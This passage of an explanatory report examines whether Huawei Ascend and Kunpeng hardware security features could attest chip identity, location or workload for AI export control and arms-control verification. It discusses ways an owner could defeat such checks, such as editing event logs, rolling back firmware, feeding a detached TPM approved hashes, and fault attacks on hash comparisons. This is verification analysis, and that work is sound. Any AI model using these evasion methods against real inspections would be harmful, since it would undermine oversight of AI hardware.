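# Documented security features of Huawei Ascend accelerators and Kunpeng servers, and whether they could report chip identity, location or workload

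## Huawei's AI servers and what a trustworthy report would need

Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and computing company, designs AI accelerator chips called Ascend, which do the matrix arithmetic that makes up most of the work of training and running a neural network. Huawei calls them neural processing units, or NPUs. It also designs Kunpeng, a line of general-purpose server processors on the Arm architecture, and sells both in cards, servers and clusters under the name Atlas. The chips have security features that include checks on start-up software, isolated regions of memory and keys held in hardware. These features are meant to let commercial customers, such as a hospital or a bank, run a model on rented machines without the machines' administrators reading their data or tampering with the model. It is less clear whether the same features could also give an outside party a report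 that the owner cannot forge, showing which chip is running, where it is, or what it is computing.

People want such reports from AI chips to help enforce trade restrictions and arms control. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have evaded the rules on a large scale. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate of over 450,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The Chip Security Act, a bill to verify the location of exported chips, is a candidate for inclusion in the annual US defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). For arms control, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, argue that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot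 check that rivals do the same. They list security features built into AI chips as one of six ways to check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes, among other measures, a registry of who owns AI chips and where they are. The Chip Security Act applies to chips in two US export-control categories, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, so it would have little practical effect on what Huawei makes and sells in China. An agreement that bound China would have to count Chinese-made chips too, and Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, see no sign that sales of Nvidia's H200 are changing China's drive to build its own AI hardware.

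### Inside an Atlas server

An Atlas server contains three kinds of computer: a host processor, several NPUs and a management controller. Each runs its own firmware, the built-in software that starts a device and controls its hardware.

The host processor runs the operating system and the customer's programs, and sends work to the NPUs. It is often a Kunpeng. Huawei's *Atlas 800I A2 Inference Server User Guide* (2025) describes a machine with Kunpeng 920 and Ascend 910 processors, and Huawei's *Atlas 900 PoD* describes a rack with 32 Kunpeng 920s and 64 Ascend chips. Other models use x86 processors, the type made by Intel and AMD. Huawei's *Atlas 800 Training Server* lists two Intel processors and eight Ascend chips for model 9010, and Huawei's *Supported Hardware and Operating Systems* lists the newer Atlas 800T A2 with either an Arm or an x86 host. Huawei also sells Ascend chips on separate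 accelerator cards, and its *Ascend Product Overview* lists several. A security feature of the Kunpeng processor therefore protects only some of the machines that use Ascend chips, while a feature on the NPU itself is present in every machine that uses that chip.

The NPU is a computer in its own right and could in principle produce a signed report without relying on the host. *Ascend-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Huawei's Zurich research centre and ETH Zurich, describes the Ascend 910A as a chip with 32 cores for neural-network operations, four general-purpose cores and a separate control processor. When the power comes on, the control processor boots a minimal Linux kernel. It then runs the NPU's firmware and manages the link to the host over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its add-on devices. The chip also has a hardware security module, a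 small protected unit from which its security checks start. A large machine would produce many reports, since each node of the cluster in Huawei's *Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD* has eight modules with two Ascend chips each.

The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small separate computer that powers the server on, monitors it and updates its firmware. Huawei's version is called the iBMC. The network plan in Huawei's *Environment Requirements* gives the BMC a management connection separate from the one administrators use to log in to the operating system. An administrator, or an intruder who has taken over the iBMC, can therefore reach the machine through it even when the operating system is down.

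According to Huawei's *Importance and Value of Trusted Computing*, a page of the Kunpeng manuals, lower layers can constrain the software above them but that software cannot constrain them, so an operating system has no effective defence against an attack from the firmware beneath it. Kunpeng server firmware, as Huawei defines it, includes the BIOS (the host's start-up code), the iBMC software and the firmware of individual devices. A program that runs at the top of this stack and reports facts about the machine can be no more reliable than the layers beneath it.

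### Hashes, keys and attestation

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length, which is 256 bits in the widely used SHA-256. Changing a single bit of the file produces a very different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. Two parties can therefore check whether they have the same version of some firmware by comparing hashes. Engineers call the hash of software, taken as the machine loads it, a measurement.

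A digital signature uses two keys, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that the signer gives out. Anyone with the public key can confirm that a message came from the holder of the private key and has not changed since, though a valid signature does not make the message true. They also need to know whose public key it is, which they can learn from a certificate, a signed statement that a key belongs to a given device or company. Certificates can form a chain. For example, a manufacturer might use its root key to sign a certificate for a factory's key, and the factory might use that key to sign a certificate for each chip. Someone checking a chip then needs only the root public key in advance and can use it to verify each certificate in turn.

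Every such series of checks starts from a root of trust, a part that nothing else checks. In a chip, this is usually a small amount of code in read-only memory and a key, or the hash of a key, stored in eFuses. An eFuse is a microscopic link that the factory can blow once and nobody can restore, so a row of them stores a number permanently. If that number is the hash of the manufacturer's public key, an intruder with full control of the operating system still cannot substitute their own key. The *Computing Infrastructure Security Technical White Paper* (Huawei, 2025) says that both the Ascend NPUs and the BMC chips have hardware roots of trust.

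A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region of processor and memory that the hardware isolates from everything outside it, including the main operating system and its administrators. Programs inside the TEE can use keys and data that the administrators cannot read.

Remote attestation puts these parts together. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an informational document that the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2023, supply the common vocabulary: an attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises the evidence, and a relying party acts on the result. In a simple exchange the verifier sends a nonce *n*, a random number it has never used before. Protected hardware in the attester holds a private key *k*, the device's identity *i* and the measurement *m* of the software it loaded. It sends back *i*, *m* and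 *n* with the signature

*s* = Sign(*k*, *i* ‖ *m* ‖ *n*),

where the bars mean that the three values stand end to end. The verifier checks *s* against the public key in the device's certificate and follows the certificate up to the manufacturer's root key. It then confirms that *n* is the number it has just sent and compares *m* with the hash of the approved software.

An Atlas server could hold a dozen or more attesters. Birkholz and colleagues describe a similar case, a large router in which each slot produces evidence about itself and a main slot collects and forwards it. In an Atlas server, the host or the iBMC could collect the evidence. Either could withhold an NPU's report, but could not forge one without that NPU's key.

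### Identity, location and workload

An identity report distinguishes one physical chip from all others, including chips of the same model with the same firmware. A server's serial number is not enough, because a technician can move cards between servers.

A location report gives the place of that same chip at a stated time and to a stated precision, such as a country or a single data centre. It is useless without the identity report, because the location could be that of a different chip. The storage chapter of Huawei's white paper presents attestation as a way to settle "where are the communication parties", but the checks it describes cover firmware, operating systems and security policies, and do not establish geographic location. Even a correct location does not show who is using the chip over a network. Washington has aimed new rules at this kind of remote access, according to Associated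 Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

A workload report covers what the chip ran over a stated period: which program, on which model and data, and how much computation. This differs from a report on the state of the system software. The measurement report that Huawei describes for its NPUs contains the chip's identity and security status, which do not reveal the workload, because a chip with genuine firmware can train any model. Baker and colleagues hold that checking almost any rule on AI development comes down to identifying the models, data and code in use. They list as an open research problem how to identify these when the system software is verifiable but the owner may disguise the work.

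### Four requirements

An outsider should trust a report of a chip's identity, location or workload only if protected hardware produces the claim, a key that cannot leave that hardware signs it, the report is fresh, and someone other than the owner can check it.

Protected hardware is needed because a machine that reports on itself could falsify the report. Birkholz and colleagues require the component that takes the measurements to be separate from the one being measured, so that the measured software cannot edit its own record. A protected signing chip is not enough to ensure this. The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standard security chip, takes no measurements itself and signs what another component sends it, so a false measurement can carry a valid signature.

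According to the same document, in many cases even the device's owner must be unable to extract the key. Anyone with a copy can sign as that chip from any computer. Protection ranges from ordinary separation between programs, through TEEs, to special hardware that resists an attacker who opens the chip package or disturbs its power supply. An owner who wants to deceive an inspector has the chip in his own building and as much time as he likes, so the key needs protection at the upper end of that range. If the factory generates the key outside the chip and copies it in, another copy may survive. If the chip generates its own key, the private key never leaves the chip, but the factory still has to make sure that it certifies that chip's public key and not an impostor's.

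A report is fresh only if both its signature and its content are recent. A nonce proves that the device signed the report after the verifier sent the request, but the device may have stored the content at start-up, weeks earlier. This may do little harm for firmware that loads once at start-up, but a stored location would be useless because the device could have moved since.

To check a report, an outside verifier needs a certificate path to a root key it accepts, a way to learn of revoked certificates, and reference values, which are the hashes that approved software should have. For Ascend chips, Huawei would naturally issue all three, which raises the question of whether the verifier can trust the company. The owner can also unplug the machine, but Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation, as nuclear non-proliferation practice does.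 Even a report that meets all four conditions can be inaccurate, because a chip can put a valid signature on a poor estimate of its position.

An inspector might use an ordinary serial-number readout to check whether eight particular Ascend chips are still in a data centre in Shenzhen. The operator would run a management command on the host, which prints eight serial numbers, and email the list to the inspector.

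The operator controls the driver and operating system that displayed the numbers, and either could be made to print any numbers. The numbers are also unsigned, so the operator could have typed them from an old invoice. Nothing shows that the list was produced on the day of the request. A date on the printout would prove little, since the system clock can be changed. Huawei's *Security Attacks and Threats*, another page of the Kunpeng manuals, lists this as a threat to servers, along with firmware tampering through the operating system and hardware replacement. The inspector can check the list only against sales records, which show that chips with those numbers once existed. The chips could now be in another country, and a second operator could be sending the same eight numbers to a second inspector.

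### What the documents can establish

Most of the public information about the security of these machines comes from Huawei, and some of its documents are stronger evidence than others. The white paper, dated 18 September 2025, is the broadest, with chapters on processors, storage, cloud and networks. Huawei issued it "AS IS", without warranties, and warns in the opening notice that some of the features may lie outside what a given customer has bought. The paper covers both existing products and plans. Huawei writes that Kunpeng "will launch" native hardware for Arm's newer confidential-computing design, and it assigns one set of access controls to "the next-generation Ascend platform". The passage on the NPU's own TEE is in the present tense but names no chip model, so it is good evidence of how Huawei conceives the design but poor evidence that any particular server has it.

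The Kunpeng manuals describe the product more directly. They document that a feature exists and how an administrator turns it on, but not whether anyone has done so. Huawei writes in them that trusted computing is configured to customers' requirements, so a buyer's server may lack some of it. The manuals also contain little about an Ascend card in an Intel machine, because they cover the host.

openEuler is an open-source Linux distribution that Huawei started and lists as the operating system for Atlas 800T A2 servers with Arm hosts. Anyone can read its source code to see exactly which fields an attestation report contains and which of them the verifying program compares. But reading the code can't confirm that a machine in a data centre runs it unaltered, or reveal what any closed firmware underneath does.

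Under Common Criteria, an international certification scheme, an independent licensed laboratory evaluates one named version of a product against a written list of security claims. The assurance level, from 1 to 7, reflects the depth of the examination. Huawei states in the white paper that boot firmware, the firmware of the hardware security module and the iBMC software have passed at levels 4 and 5, with added requirements. Such a certificate is stronger evidence than the company's own statements, but only for the version and the claims it names. An evaluation of whether firmware resists tampering would not establish that the chip can prove its identity to a foreign inspector.

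Research papers describe the mechanisms in the most detail but offer the least assurance about what Huawei ships. Dhar and colleagues built their confidential-computing system by modifying the firmware of an Ascend 910A, and ran language models on it with a slowdown of under one per cent in the cases they highlight. Because they changed no hardware, their prototype is strong evidence that the existing silicon can support the design, but it does not show that cards in use run the modified firmware. They also assume that the NPU itself is trustworthy and exclude side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from traces such as timing or power use. Trusting the NPU is reasonable for a customer worried about a cloud operator, but it is a much larger assumption for an inspector worried about the chip's owner.

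## Secure boot and signed firmware updates

Secure boot restricts which firmware an Atlas server will run. Each start-up stage checks the digital signature on the next stage and starts it only if the signature is valid. The Kunpeng processor, the iBMC and the Ascend NPU each have a chain of these checks, which begins with a key value in the chip's eFuses. Huawei documents the Kunpeng and iBMC chains in detail but covers the NPU's in a few sentences, although the NPU is the chip whose identity, location and workload an outside party would want to know.

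### The Kunpeng processor

According to Huawei's *Secure Boot*, a page of the Kunpeng manuals, the host processor first runs the unchangeable code in its boot ROM. That code loads BaseBIOS, the first piece of updatable firmware. BaseBIOS loads the UEFI firmware, the modern form of the BIOS, which sets up the hardware. The UEFI firmware then loads the option ROMs, which are small programs that plug-in cards supply for the host to run at start-up. It also loads the OS loader, which starts the operating system.

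The header of the BaseBIOS file contains Huawei's root public key. The boot ROM hashes this key and compares the result with the hash in the eFuses. (An RSA key can be 4,096 bits long and its SHA-256 hash is only 256, so storing the hash saves space.) If the two match, the boot ROM verifies the signature on a level-2 certificate, which vouches for a second key. BaseBIOS later uses the same certificate to check the UEFI firmware and other boot firmware. If *R* is the root public key, *e* the eFuse value, *C* the level-2 certificate, *L* the public key in it and *F* the firmware, the processor goes on only if

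Hash(*R*) = *e*, Verify(*R*, *C*) = true and Verify(*L*, *F*) = true.

A scheme with two levels lets a manufacturer lock the root private key away and use the second key for everyday signing.

A server owner who wants to run their own UEFI firmware could sign it with their own key and put that key at the head of the chain, but the key's hash would not match *e* and the boot ROM would stop. If they left Huawei's key in place, they would need a signature that only Huawei's private key can produce. They also cannot change *e*, because the eFuses cannot be rewritten.

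On Kunpeng servers, the boot ROM must verify BaseBIOS, and BaseBIOS must verify the UEFI firmware. The UEFI firmware can then verify the option ROMs and the OS loader, but this check is optional and off by default. Huawei says the default keeps the server compatible with different operating systems and follows industry practice. By default, a Kunpeng server therefore starts with Huawei-signed firmware and then runs whatever OS loader is on the disk.

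Switching on the last check would not help an inspector much. It is useful to a bank that wants to stop an intruder from replacing its system software, but the BIOS accepts certificates that the customer imports, either Microsoft's or the customer's own. The owner can therefore still choose the operating system and falsify a serial-number readout.

### The iBMC

A second chain starts in the iBMC chip, which powers up before the host. Its boot ROM uses the value in its own eFuses to verify the firmware of the chip's security core, and the checks continue layer by layer to the server's BIOS. The operating system can start only after the BIOS has passed. On a Kunpeng server, chains starting in two separate chips therefore verify the host's firmware. An Atlas server with Intel processors has no Kunpeng boot ROM, so it lacks the host chain described above.

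The *Security Target of Huawei iBMC* (Huawei, 2022), which lists the security claims against which a laboratory evaluated the firmware, describes secure boot in more detail. It applies to version 3.03.00.21 on a dedicated chip, the Hi1711, and to the Atlas 800 models 9000, 9010 and 3000 and the Atlas 500 Pro 3000. Each firmware package contains a public key. The previous boot stage hashes that key, compares the result with a trusted hash, and then checks the package's signature using 2,048-bit RSA and SHA-512. The trusted hash comes from the eFuses or from a package that has already passed these checks.

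The host takes no part in this sequence, so a compromised operating system cannot interfere with it. If a package fails, the iBMC discards it and tries a reserve copy. If the iBMC cannot recover, it shuts down its services, and only a physically present administrator can restart it in a maintenance mode.

Some server makers buy Huawei's Kunpeng boards and write their own management firmware. Huawei's *Secure Boot Application for Partners' BMC* describes a partner mode in which a signature on the hash of the partner's root certificate extends the chain of trust to the partner's key. Huawei presumably issues this signature, since the chip trusts Huawei's key. The partner then signs its own firmware and can release new versions without asking Huawei to sign each one.

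### The Ascend NPU

Huawei states in its white paper that the NPUs' roots of trust support secure boot and DICE, a standard way to derive device keys from a chip secret and the hash of the firmware. It also states that the roots of trust protect against chip tampering and malicious code. In this passage, Huawei does not name the start-up stages or the signature algorithm, or specify which checks are mandatory.

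Much of the wording also appears in *Hardware RoT*, a page of Huawei's Kunpeng manuals, with "Kunpeng processors" in place of "Ascend NPUs". Both texts list the same certified firmware. This suggests that the two chips share their early boot code, though Huawei does not say so in either text. If they do share it, the Kunpeng boot chain would be a good guide to the Ascend one.

Dhar and colleagues, Huawei researchers in Zurich, give the best account. They write that the manufacturer embeds a root key in the NPU's eFuses and that nobody can extract it. During start-up, the control processor checks whether the firmware image was signed with this key, which stops an attacker from installing an unsigned one. The firmware includes the task scheduler and the memory manager, so whoever controls it controls what the chip runs and which memory the host can read. A complete chain would also need an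 earlier stage to check the first code the control processor runs, as the boot ROM does on Kunpeng.

It is unclear how far this account applies to the cards Huawei sells. The researchers' modified firmware either had a valid Huawei signature, which Huawei's own staff could have obtained, or ran on a card that did not enforce the signature check.

At least one Ascend product has a fuse that the owner can set. Huawei's *efuse-tool工具介绍*, a Chinese-language introduction to a fuse-burning tool, uses the Atlas 200I DK A2 developer kit as its example. The tool works only for the root (administrator) user, and only outside virtual machines and containers. It has commands to check whether a field called "hboot2" has been burned and to burn it. Huawei warns that burning the field is irreversible and could leave the product unable to return to its earlier functions. The field's name suggests the second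 stage of the boot. If burning it turns on a boot check, that check is inactive on every board whose owner has not run the command. A developer kit is a poor guide to data-centre cards, but this example is a reason not to assume that every Ascend chip ships with the same protections active.

Huawei has published the order of the checks, the location of each key and the default settings for Kunpeng, but for the Ascend NPU there is only a general assurance and one paragraph in a research paper. Ascend chips probably refuse unsigned firmware, since Huawei claims secure boot for them and has the technology in its other chips. An inspector who needed to rely on this would have to ask Huawei for the details or test a card.

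### How updates reach the chips

An administrator updates the NPU's firmware from the host. Huawei Cloud's *Upgrading the Ascend NPU Firmware* covers the Atlas 800 training server (model 9000), where the update is a single executable ".run" file. The administrator runs the file as root, first with the option "--check", which tests the package's "consistency and integrity", and then with "--upgrade", which installs the firmware. The new firmware takes effect after a reboot. In Huawei's *安装NPU驱动固件*, a Chinese guide to installing the NPU driver and firmware, the root user also uploads and installs the packages. On a server that hosts virtual machines, the firmware is installed only on the physical machine, while the driver must also be installed in each virtual machine. The hardware's operator, not the tenant who rents it, therefore chooses the NPU's firmware version.

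The check option can catch a damaged download, but it is weak evidence of where the file came from, because the file checks itself and Huawei Cloud does not mention a signature. A forged package could report success whatever it contained, and an administrator who ran it to check it would already have given the forger's code full control of the host. Protection against a forged package has to come from outside it, either from a separate signature that the administrator verifies first or from the NPU. If the NPU works as Dhar and colleagues describe, a forged image could reach the card's storage but would fail the signature check at the next start.

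Huawei describes a stricter procedure for updating the iBMC's own firmware. An authorised user uploads the new package over an encrypted connection. Before writing it to the file system, the iBMC verifies the signature with a public key whose hash matches the eFuse value, and then checks the version number. It keeps the old firmware until the server has started successfully with the new one. The iBMC also installs BIOS updates, and on a Kunpeng server the processor checks the new BIOS again at startup.

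### Old versions, revoked keys and debugging

A firmware signature stays valid even after someone finds a flaw in the firmware, so an owner could try to reinstall an old version that Huawei signed and exploit its known flaw. Rollback protection prevents this by storing a minimum version number that nobody can lower and rejecting any older firmware.

The iBMC rejects any package with a version number lower than the reference value in its one-time-programmable memory. When an update makes an older version invalid, the iBMC records this permanently in the eFuses. Huawei can therefore block dangerous old versions without blocking harmless ones. The *Huawei BaseBIOS 2.0 Security Target* (Huawei, 2022) describes a similar safeguard in BaseBIOS, which uses a counter in one-time-programmable memory. If the image BaseBIOS is about to load has a lower version than the counter, BaseBIOS tries a recovery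 copy and resets the chip if that fails too.

Key revocation addresses the theft or misuse of a signing key. The firmware of Huawei's hardware security module (HSM) treats an upgrade as failed if the key in the image's certificate has been revoked. The corresponding lists of failures for BaseBIOS and the iBMC do not include a revoked key. None of these mechanisms could remedy the loss of Huawei's root private key, because chips already sold have a hash of the matching public key in their eFuses. Huawei also cannot fix a flaw in the boot ROM of a chip that has left the factory.

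Debugging functions let engineers read memory and step through code, so they can be used to bypass all the other checks. BaseBIOS has a mechanism that completely disables its debugging functions once development is over, after which any attempt to use them makes start-up fail. A manufacturer still has to apply this mechanism, and it covers only the software's own functions, so it does not show whether Huawei locks the physical debug port on the Ascend cards it sells. Dhar and colleagues list inspecting the NPU's memory among the debugging methods that the chip and its software normally offer, and their prototype blocks such commands.

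Huawei Cloud's instructions for updating the NPU's firmware do not mention rollback protection or revocation. The NPU may have both, particularly if it shares its early boot code with Kunpeng. If an agreement required firmware with a new reporting function, an owner of an NPU without rollback protection could install that firmware for an inspection and return to the old version afterwards.

### What the laboratories evaluated

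All four items that Huawei lists as certified for both chip families are firmware. Each evaluation leaves some of the security to the surrounding hardware or people.

| Firmware | Evaluated version | Level | Taken for granted or left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boot ROM code (BSBC) | 2.0, B003 | EAL5+ | Resistance to side-channel and fault attacks |
| BaseBIOS | 2.0, B006 | EAL5+ | Protection of the hardware against physical, fault and side-channel attacks |
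| HSM management firmware | 2.0, B006 | EAL4+ | HSM hardware, boot firmware, host processor |
| iBMC | 3.03.00.21 | EAL4+ | Hi1711 chip and its boot ROM, host, physical security |

The number is the Common Criteria assurance level, and the plus sign stands for added requirements. For the first three items, the additions are stronger security at the development sites and the most demanding grade of vulnerability analysis. TÜV Rheinland's *Certificate* for the iBMC adds only a requirement on how the developer handles reported flaws. Its *Certificate* for an earlier iBMC version lists a lower rating, EAL2 with the same addition.

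The HSM shows how narrow such an evaluation can be. It has its own processor, memory, boot ROM, eFuses and cryptographic circuits, separate from the rest of the chip. Huawei's *HSM 2.0 management firmware security target* (2023) divides the HSM's software into three layers: the boot ROM code, BaseBIOS, and the management firmware, which runs after the first two finish. The management firmware handles keys and upgrades, and provides device identity and attestation services, which go beyond secure boot. *Comparing certificates*, a page in the sec-certs database of security certificates, lists a certification report for this firmware, with SGS Brightsight as the laboratory.

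The evaluation covered the management firmware and its manuals. The security target assumes that the HSM's hardware and boot firmware have their own certificates, and that the hardware resists probing, induced faults and side-channel attacks. It also assumes that the host's BIOS and the secure operating system through which programs reach the HSM are trustworthy. It describes the chip as part of network equipment "such as firewalls and routers", kept where no unauthorised person has physical access.

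The evaluation covered only the firmware's design, testing and delivery. Huawei leaves the later phases to the certification of a complete product. In one of those phases, the manufacturer installs the HSM on a board and sets the platform's keys and certificates. A verifier would need to know about this step in particular, because a factory could keep a copy of a device's key then.

In *Hardware RoT*, Huawei says that the HSM in its Kunpeng processors resists side-channel attacks, fault injection and physical attacks. However, *Certification Report Huawei BSBC 2.0* (Kvassnes, 2022) records that the evaluators of the boot ROM code spent one week on penetration testing, all of it on a single software attack. They tried no side-channel or fault attacks because Huawei does not claim that the boot ROM code resists them on its own. A fault attack might, for instance, briefly drop the supply voltage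 while the chip compares two hashes, so that it skips the comparison and accepts a forged key.

The evaluators ran their test on a multi-core processor designed for communications equipment. It is one of the HSM-equipped chips that Huawei intends the boot ROM code for, but it is not described as a Kunpeng or an Ascend. The certificate is good evidence that the boot code does what Huawei says on this kind of chip, but much weaker evidence that it does so on an Atlas card in its owner's possession.

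Even so, the laboratory reviewed the implementation in depth, found no exploitable vulnerability, and drew on audits of sites in Hangzhou, Suzhou and Dongguan. A Dutch laboratory has therefore already examined the most sensitive code in Huawei's chips, with the company's cooperation. But other governments need not accept all of its findings. According to Kvassnes, the worldwide recognition arrangement covers a certificate of this type only up to EAL2, and recognition beyond that level depends on a separate European agreement.

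The iBMC evaluation assumes that administrators are selected for their trustworthiness and that the room keeps attackers out. For an inspector, these assumptions are a bigger problem than the choice of test chip, because neither holds if the suspect is the owner, who appoints the administrators and controls access to the room.

### Adding a report by update

Secure boot produces no evidence that a remote party can check. If the checks succeed, the machine starts, and if they fail, it stops or loads a backup copy. Someone next to a genuine Ascend card that enforces the checks could infer that its firmware came from Huawei because the card works. Someone in another country would first need proof that the card exists and is genuine. Measured boot, by contrast, records what a machine has loaded so that the machine can report it later.

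Secure boot determines who could add a reporting function to chips already in use. New NPU firmware might sign the chip's identifier, time its replies to a distant server or count its operations, within the limits of the hardware. The prototype by Dhar and colleagues shows that firmware alone can add a good deal of functionality. But the NPU would run new firmware only if Huawei had signed it, so a foreign government, an inspectorate or a cloud customer could write such firmware but could not install it. They could instead write a program for the host's operating system, but the owner could alter it. The main exception to Huawei's control is the management firmware of servers in partner mode, where the server maker could add its own function.

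The same protection would stop an owner from removing the function once it was installed, as long as the signature checks hold and the chip blocks older versions. The owner would still have to install the update, though. Rollback protection prevents a return to a version that Huawei has invalidated, but it does not force an owner to update. An agreement could set a minimum version, but the inspector would then need to know which version each card was running. In Huawei Cloud's procedure, the administrator checks the version by displaying a file on the host called "version.info", which anyone with root access can edit.

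Huawei's signature on a reporting function would show that Huawei approved the code, but the code could still misreport. Outsiders would find this hard to check. BaseBIOS and the HSM firmware are stored encrypted in flash memory, so a laboratory that copied the memory of a seized server could not read them without Huawei's help. An inspectorate would need access to the source code, and a way to confirm that the signed image was built from it, before it could treat the function's reports as more than Huawei's own claims.

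## Measured boot and remote attestation of the server

Secure boot blocks unapproved software, while measured boot, which Huawei calls "trusted boot", records what the machine loads. In measured boot, each start-up stage hashes the next one, stores the hash where later software cannot erase it, and then runs that stage whatever the hash is. When a Kunpeng server powers on, according to Huawei's *Trusted Boot*, the processor's root of trust checks the signature on the BIOS and records the BIOS's hash. The BIOS then records the hash of the OS loader. By default, the server does not check the loader's signature, so its owner can start any operating system. The loader's hash is useful because it lets a remote verifier detect this later.

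### The extend rule

The hashes go into a TPM, which keeps them in platform configuration registers (PCRs). Software cannot write a value into a PCR. It can only ask the TPM to extend the register, which means that the TPM joins the new measurement to the old contents, hashes the two together and stores the result:

new value = Hash(old value ‖ measurement).

Suppose a register starts at 0 and the server measures its UEFI firmware, boot loader and kernel in turn. Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so this example replaces SHA-256 with a toy rule: multiply the old value by 31, add the measurement, and keep the remainder after dividing by 997. The approved versions of the three stages have measurements of 412, 75 and 630.

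| Start-up | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved software | 412 | 883 | 87 |
| Altered boot loader (76 instead of 75) | 412 | 884 | 118 |
| Boot loader and kernel in reverse order | 412 | 441 | 785 |

The altered boot loader changes the register's final value even though the kernel loaded after it is genuine. Recording the same three measurements in a different order also changes the value, so a single register can represent the whole sequence.

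The toy rule is insecure because an attacker whose register held 118 could extend it with 417 and get back to 87. Nobody knows a practical way to find such a number for SHA-256. An altered boot loader could send the TPM a false hash for the kernel, but it could not remove its own hash, which the previous stage recorded before running it. The register returns to its starting value only when the machine restarts.

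The sequence starts with the core root of trust for measurement, which is code that is not itself measured. On Kunpeng servers, the processor's hardware protects this code. Huawei also notes that each stage runs immediately after it is measured, which leaves an attacker little time to swap the code.

### Quotes and event logs

A TPM has 24 PCRs. According to Huawei's *Remote Attestation*, PCR 0 covers the BIOS, PCR 2 the UEFI drivers and applications, PCR 7 the secure boot status, and PCRs 8 and above the kernel. An inspector could therefore use PCR 7 to learn whether the owner has turned on the optional check of the OS loader.

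When a verifier sends a nonce, the TPM signs it together with the PCR values, using an attestation key stored inside the chip. The signed result is called a quote.

The PCR values alone show only whether the whole sequence matched an approved one. To find out which part differed, the verifier also needs the event log, which lists the individual measurements in order. The log is an ordinary file that the owner can edit, so the verifier replays it, starting from the register's initial value and applying the extend rule to each entry, and compares the result with the quote. In the toy example, the true log of 412, 76 and 630 gives 118, which matches the quote and shows that the boot loader is the unapproved part. If the owner changes 76 to 75 in the log, the replay gives 87, and the verifier can tell that the log is false because the result does not match the quote.

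These registers record what the host processor ran. PCR 2 could cover an option ROM that the host runs for an Ascend card, but not the firmware that runs on the NPU's own processors.

### What the servers include

Huawei describes Ascend servers as "compatible with standard TPMs", but a compatible server may not contain one. An inspector could therefore find Atlas servers in use that have no TPM and so cannot produce a TPM quote.

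A standard TPM could come from a manufacturer other than Huawei. A foreign inspector would then check the TPM's signature against that manufacturer's certificate, which might be reassuring, but the measurements would still come from Huawei's firmware. If the TPM is a separate module, an owner could also try to connect it to another computer and send it the hashes of approved software, which the TPM would sign.

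China has its own counterpart to the TPM, the Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM). openEuler's *Trusted Computing* describes the TCM as part of a larger unit, the Trusted Platform Control Module (TPCM), which has its own processor, memory and operating system. Unlike a TPM, a TPCM actively monitors the host and can enforce a policy on it. But once the host's operating system is running, the TPCM gets its data from an agent inside that system, and an intruder who controlled the system might falsify the data.

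openEuler lists only one server that supports the TPCM, the TaiShan 200 (model 2280) VF, a general-purpose Kunpeng machine, with one type of BMC card, the BC83SMMC. The buyer also needs an agent from a company called HTTC and, from a third-party vendor, a management centre that stores the policies and reference values. openEuler lists no Atlas server, so there is little reason to expect a TPCM in one.

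### Kunpeng Security Libraries

A quote is useful only if someone collects and checks it, and Huawei released open-source software called the Kunpeng Security Libraries to do this. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM standard, introduced the software in *Huawei launches open-source Kunpeng Security Libraries project to enable trusted computing* (2022). A client program runs on each working server, and a central service runs on a separate management server. The service issues a certificate for the attestation key in each server's TPM. It then receives the servers' reports, compares them with reference values and gives administrators the result.

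The client contacts the service at regular intervals (every five seconds in openEuler's sample settings), and the service puts its requests in the replies. The working server therefore does not have to open a new network port, which an attacker could target. If a server cannot reach the service directly, a hub can forward its reports.

In 2022, remote attestation was complete for whole servers and partly working for containers (isolated packages of software that share one kernel). For PCIe devices, which include Ascend accelerator cards, it was at an early design stage. openEuler's manual now lists a command for querying a device's status and describes how an administrator can store reference values for a device. It does not explain how a card would measure its own firmware or sign the result.

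The software suits an administrator who already trusts the machines and wants to detect later changes. The service can extract reference values from a server automatically and update them when the server is upgraded. If the owner had already altered the server, the altered state would become the reference. The administrator can also delete reports, or run the client in a test mode that reads prepared files when no physical TPM is usable. An inspector would therefore need to run the service independently and get the reference values from another source.

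### Global Trust Authority

openEuler's Global Trust Authority is an attestation service that handles more kinds of hardware. openEuler's *AGENTS.md*, a guide for people and programs that work on its code, describes an agent on the machine under examination and a separate attestation service. Each type of evidence has two plug-ins: an attester, which collects the evidence on the machine, and a verifier, which checks it on the server. Developers can add a new kind of chip by writing another pair.

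The service accepts two kinds of TPM 2.0 quote, one for the boot and one for files measured while the system runs. It also accepts evidence from iTrustee (Huawei's secure operating system), DICE, and confidential virtual machines that use virtCCA or Arm's CCA. It accepts evidence from Ascend NPUs as well, so it can receive evidence about the AI chip and not only the host.

Separate modules handle nonces and check the attestation key's certificates. After the verifier plug-in examines the evidence, the service issues a signed token containing the result. Another program, such as one that hands out decryption keys, can then check the token's signature without parsing TPM logs or Ascend reports. A key manager keeps all of the service's keys in a dedicated secrets store instead of in readable files.

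The tokens follow a standard format. IETF's *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* lists what such a token can contain, including a chip's make and model, measurements of its software, and its GPS location. However, openEuler does not list a positioning system among its evidence types.

Anyone who accepts a token trusts whoever runs the service. An owner who ran their own copy could change a verifier plug-in to approve everything, and the resulting token would still have a valid signature. Because the code is open source, an inspectorate could run its own copy and read what each plug-in compares. It would still need to get root certificates for the hardware and a list of approved hashes from elsewhere.

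The project appears to be moving toward ordinary use. openEuler's *Resolved Issues* includes an entry for it among the packages for a long-term release, 24.03 LTS SP3. But the project's automated pipeline checks new code only for style and common faults, and developers have to run the tests on their own machines.

### Huawei Cloud's QingTian cards

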